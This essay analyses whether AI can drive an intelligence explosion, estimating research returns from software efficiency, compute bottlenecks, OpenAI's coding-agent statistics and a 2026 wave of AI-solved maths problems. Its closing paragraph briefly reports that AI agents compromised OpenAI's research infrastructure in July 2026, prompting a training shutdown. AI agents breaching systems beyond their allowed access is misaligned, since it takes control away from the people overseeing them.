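*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If human labour grows by 4 per cent a year, AI labour multiplies more than twentyfold each year. Once the AI total is about as large as the human one, the combined total will grow at roughly the AI rate.

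The general solution for knowledge, F(q) = S, lets us calculate how much research this would take. Suppose research effort has long grown by 5 per cent a year, and λ is 1. All research so far amounts to about 20 years of work at today's level of effort. After another century of the same growth, the total would be 131 times as large. To reach that total in a decade, people and machines would have to do about 2,700 years' worth of research at today's level. Research input that slightly more than doubled every year would be enough. If AI labour matched human labour today and then grew twentyfold every year, reaching the same total would take about three years.

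The form of w(q) does not affect this calculation, because it concerns only when the world would reach a state of knowledge that it was going to reach anyway. Under the pessimistic assumption that ideas accumulate only with the logarithm of research, every tenfold increase in total effort adds the same amount to the stock of ideas. The next century would then bring less new knowledge than under a more optimistic form, but producing it would still take 2,700 years at the present level of effort.

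Under all these forms, a tenfold increase in total research yields about 47 years of progress at the old pace, and a second century of progress would take 131 times as much work as the first. The projection therefore depends on how long AI labour can keep multiplying and on whether thinking is the bottleneck in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where slow or expensive experiments limit research. The argument doesn't require a high φ, because the acceleration comes from N.

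### Measuring r in software

Measuring r depends on a good record of research input, which is often missing. Erdil and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish as a test case because its developers have updated it frequently and its efficiency is easy to track. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency rose with many small fluctuations and one large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. Since neural networks originated outside chess programming, a count of chess programmers leaves out most of the research behind the jump and would make r look too high. A count of everyone working on game-playing programs would be too broad. Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice of whom to count matters most in young fields, where a narrow count starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one.

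They also propose a minimum test for any measure of research input. It should fit the data on progress significantly better than an equation in which λ is 0, meaning research effort has no effect. They found that often no available measure passes. Data that can't distinguish some effect from none can hardly settle whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, though nobody concludes from this that research is useless.

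For AI software, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance falls about threefold a year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use, add roughly another threefold gain. In the table, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by each of several possible growth rates of research input.

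| Yearly growth of research input | r, training efficiency only (3-fold) | r, with later improvements (9-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The top row might describe the number of researchers at a fast-growing company. The bottom row uses the growth rate of computing power in the largest training runs since 2010, which is relevant if computing power for experiments has grown equally fast. The estimate of r varies almost eightfold across the table, mostly because of choices about what to count. The method also assumes that efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for a long time, which is doubtful in a field this young.

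### Does computing power hold research back?

Erdil and colleagues say that studies of software can miss some inputs, such as computing power for experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a laboratory with twice as many researchers and no more chips may not progress twice as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

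Some evidence on the size of this effect comes from a survey of OpenAI's own researchers, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. (Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs on their own.) If those two losses are equally bad, computing power matters more than staff. Suppose research input is a product of powers:

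input = (computing power)^a · (labour)^b, with a + b = 1

Then 0.7^a must equal 0.6^b, which makes a about 0.59 and b about 0.41.

With these weights, if a laboratory's staff grows 1.5-fold a year and its computing power 4.5-fold, its research input grows about 2.9-fold. The estimate of r is then about 1.0 for training efficiency alone and 2.1 with the later improvements. But if the number of chips is fixed and better software only adds labour, only the labour part of research input grows with q. The threshold then becomes b·r = 1, so r has to exceed 2.4. Both estimates are below that, so the software loop would fade.

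The outcome changes if better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. When a test model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power to train, the same chips can run three times as many tests. Both parts of research input then grow with q, and the original threshold of 1 applies. The estimate that includes later improvements is well above 1, and the estimate for training efficiency alone is about 1.

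The dispute over computing power is therefore largely about the size of the experiments. Researchers who can learn what they need from small models gain from every improvement in efficiency. But if techniques that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers must test them at close to full size, and as companies build larger models, these tests use up the computing power that efficiency saves. AI research probably includes a good deal of both kinds of work. The survey answers are also hypothetical, and the weights derived from them describe small losses better than a thousandfold increase in labour. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, extra labour eventually stops helping.

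Davidson and colleagues find that fast automation overcomes bottlenecks, but this is only a partial answer. Automation can replace a person who has become the slowest part of the process, but a shortage of chips ends only when other sectors design better ones or build more. The feedback then depends on work outside software, which makes it slower.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 per cent without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March, EconoTimes reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Performance varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of their attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only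 25 per cent of their attempts to write code for running and serving models.

In the equation dq/dt = c·N^λ·q^φ, output could have risen for three reasons. Research input, N, could have grown. A new and better kind of researcher could have raised c (or N, if it is counted in units of equal ability). Or the larger stock of knowledge could have made each unit of effort more productive through q^φ, which is the only one of the three that would be evidence about φ.

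Research input rose. Agents ran for less total time than OpenAI's researchers worked until June, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 days for each human working day. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. OpenAI lists a switch to more expensive models as one possible reason for such increases, so the amount of work may have risen by less than its dollar value.

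The researchers also changed in kind. A success rate measures how well an agent does a task, and so measures the agent's ability as a researcher. OpenAI warns that human researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement in success rates may not reflect better agents. The evaluation group METR similarly concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities of publicly available models relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

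Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that progress is slower than forecasters think. Forecasters often extrapolate how long a task, measured in human working time, AI systems can complete with a given reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, extrapolating from METR's benchmark tasks gives a task length 33 times what agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times what they manage inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This is a serious objection to the forecasts, but it has little bearing on φ because it too concerns the ability of the researchers.

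Doubling the agents' success rate also need not double the speed of research. Suppose researchers spend no time on the tasks that agents complete alone, and as long as before on all the others. In March they would have got through two-to-four-hour tasks 1.3 times as fast as without agents, and in October 1.85 times as fast, an increase in speed of 43 per cent while the success rate doubled. The survey answers suggest a smaller effect on research as a whole. With the weights derived from them, keeping the agents is worth as much as raising research output by about 23 per cent.

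Agents in October may well have benefited from a larger stock of knowledge, since they could use seven more months of OpenAI's code, documentation and experimental results. But OpenAI's figures don't separate this effect from that of better models. Its more direct measures of activity don't isolate the effect either. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the available computing power had also grown significantly, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

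### The wave of mathematical results

The change in mathematics was much larger. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

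Figures from OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, suggest that a surge in research input does not explain this, because the amount of work was surprisingly small. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63 per cent of these 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the whole project used about 12,000 hours, as many as six people work in a year, and each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000 with failures included. In August, OpenAI had put the total cost of solving ten long-standing problems at about $2,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*.

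Human mathematicians have spent vastly more than six working years on these problems, so a larger N, counted in hours, cannot be the main reason. Growth in the stock of knowledge can't be either, because it was too small. Suppose that in one year the rate of solving famous problems rose tenfold and mathematical knowledge grew by 5 per cent, which is a generous estimate. φ would have to be about 47 for the larger stock alone to explain the rise. The kind of researcher, however, changed almost completely. djbinder recalls that the news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

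The new researchers do rely heavily on the existing stock of knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He had used it in a recent paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their result. Sauer found the technique and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Without the papers, those solutions would presumably have taken more work. This is evidence that φ is above 0 in mathematics, but it doesn't show how far above, because even a φ of 0.3 would produce many similar examples.

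AI might also raise φ itself. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, φ is low because each researcher can reach only a small part of what is known. A system trained on most of the mathematical literature is much less limited in this way. Better access was already helping before the recent wave. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from open to solved on a website that tracks them. Some changed status only because somebody had found or checked a solution that was years old. In the model, full access alone would raise φ to 1 but no higher.

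If the stock of knowledge has a strong effect, most of that effect is still to come. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things. Comparing how much effort similar problems take before and after the ideas have spread would test this.

A count of famous problems solved is not suited to that comparison because the supply of already famous problems is limited. Growth in the count must eventually slow, whatever φ is, and may slow sooner if researchers leave the hardest problems until last. The count is a good measure of how much better the new researchers are than the old ones at problems the old ones had chosen.

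### How to separate the three explanations

AI allows an experiment that is impossible with human researchers, because a company can keep a model unchanged. The company could give the model the same unsolved problems and the same computing power twice, once with a library of the literature up to 2016 and once with the literature up to 2026. Only the stock of knowledge would differ, so any difference in results would come from it. If the later library were 30 per cent larger and the model solved 110 problems with it instead of 100, φ would be about 0.36, whereas increasing returns would require more than 130 solved problems.

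The mathematical texts used to train the model would all have to date from before 2016, since later ones would include much of what the smaller library leaves out. The problems would also need to be a fair sample of what mathematicians want to know, because a set chosen from one fashionable field would favor whichever library covered that field better.

Outside the laboratory, companies would at least have to publish a full account of their research input, covering the running time of their agents, the hours people worked and the computing power spent on all experiments, including failed ones. They would also need a practical measure of output, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI has published parts of such an account, and according to EconoTimes it has renewed a proposal that AI laboratories publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its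 own development.

One advantage of looking for increasing returns in software rather than mathematics is that software's stock grows so fast. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 27-fold in three years. Researchers would then be 3.7 times as productive with a φ of 1.2 as with a φ of 0.8, a difference that even rough data could reveal.

The feedback loop makes φ hard to estimate. Once the number of AI researchers, N, rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, q, we can estimate only the sum λ + φ from the record of progress. A sum of 1.1 could mean a φ of 0.6 with heavy duplication of work, or a φ of 0.1 with none. Separating the two requires periods when research input changed for reasons unrelated to the software's efficiency.

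OpenAI had such an interruption in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. New restrictions in August then cut the computing power allocated to its most advanced class of models, Astra, by a further 59 per cent within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the reduction, so total research input in the affected work hardly fell. A longer interruption, or one that left the chips idle, would reveal much more about λ, and researchers could then use the same records to work out φ.
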